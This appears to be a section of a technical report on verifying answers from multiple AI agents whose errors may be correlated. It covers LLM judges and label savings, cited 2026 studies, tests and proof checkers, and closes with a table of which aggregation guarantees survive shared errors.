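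Let $r$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If the judge has graded an unlimited number of answers, the best linear correction needs $1-r^2$ times as many true labels as using true labels alone. Suppose an agent is right 85 percent of the time, and the judge accepts 85 percent of its right answers and 15 percent of its wrong ones. Then $r^2$ is about 0.33, and the correction reduces the number of labels needed from 150 to about 100.

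If the judge shares some of the agent's blind spots and accepts half of its wrong answers, $r^2$ falls to about 0.10, and the operator still needs about 135 labels. A judge trained on the same data as the agent therefore saves the fewest labels where shared errors are most common.

Better statistical methods can give somewhat more accurate estimates from a small labelled sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate together with the judge's two error rates, using the labelled sample to keep those error rates within a plausible range. The best version of this method had up to about 30 percent lower mean squared error than the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. If the range is wrong, the method introduces some bias.

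Labels add outside information only if they come from a source independent of the models being judged. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that self-improving agents need deterministic guardrails, but a model labelled 39 of the paper's 54 code-quality cases. That model was calibrated against human experts, who scored the other 15. Every agent and judge in the study also belonged to one model family. The paper discloses both limitations, which mean that agreement with its labels is partly agreement between related models.

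### Tests and proof checkers

Some checks don't depend on a model's judgment. A test runs a program and compares its output with the required result. A proof checker verifies that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. Either check can reject an answer that every agent accepts, because the check's own errors don't come from the agents' training data.

This also avoids the co-failure ceiling, which applies only to rules that must choose one of the agents' answers. If a check rejects them all, the pipeline can try again or ask a person.

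The strength of the evidence from a passed test is again a likelihood ratio. If a test passes 95 percent of correct programs and 10 percent of faulty ones, a pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 9.5. That figure applies to shared mistakes only if the test catches them as often as other mistakes. An agent that forgets a special case when writing a program may forget it again when writing the tests. The operator should therefore take the tests from the specification or from known cases, and measure how many planted faults they catch.

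A proof checker gives a stronger assurance, but only about the formal statement it checks. If an agent translates a question into the wrong formal statement, the checker can accept a valid proof that doesn't answer the question. A person, or a test with known answers, still has to confirm that the statement matches the question.

A program can only partly check a report about a contract. It can confirm a quotation or a date, but it can't settle what an ambiguous clause means, so a lawyer is needed to find a misreading that all the agents share.

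### What each guarantee requires

| Guarantee | Premise | Status when agents may share errors |
|---|---|---|
| The weighted vote is the most accurate rule | Known reliabilities and conditionally independent errors | Fails unless the weights account for the dependence |
| A large majority is almost certainly right | Many independent voters that are better than chance | Fails if errors common to all agents remain |
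| Agreement rates reveal reliability | At least three independent agents, better than chance | Fails, and can reverse the ranking |
| One vote per base model prevents extra copies from adding votes | Correct records of base models | Survives, but does not ensure a more accurate answer |
| Honest agents reach the same answer | No three fault sets cover all the agents | Survives, but the answer may be wrong |
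| A trimmed mean stays within the honest range | At most $f$ Byzantine agents out of at least $2f+1$ | Survives, but the true value may lie outside the range |
| Covariance intersection does not overstate precision | No source understates its own variance | Survives any correlation |
| The best single source gives the best worst-case result | Two possible truths, two actions and known source reliabilities | Survives any correlation |
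| Contradictions give a minimum rate of shared error | Exactly one claim in each pair is true | Survives, but misses shared flips |
| The co-failure rate limits the accuracy of any selection rule | The rule outputs one of the agents' answers, and a labelled sample estimates the rate | Survives |
| 150 labels identify the better of two agents with 95% confidence | An accuracy gap of at least 0.2 and correct labels on randomly chosen questions | Survives any correlation between the agents |
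| A valid formal proof establishes its statement | A sound checker, and a statement that matches the question | Survives |
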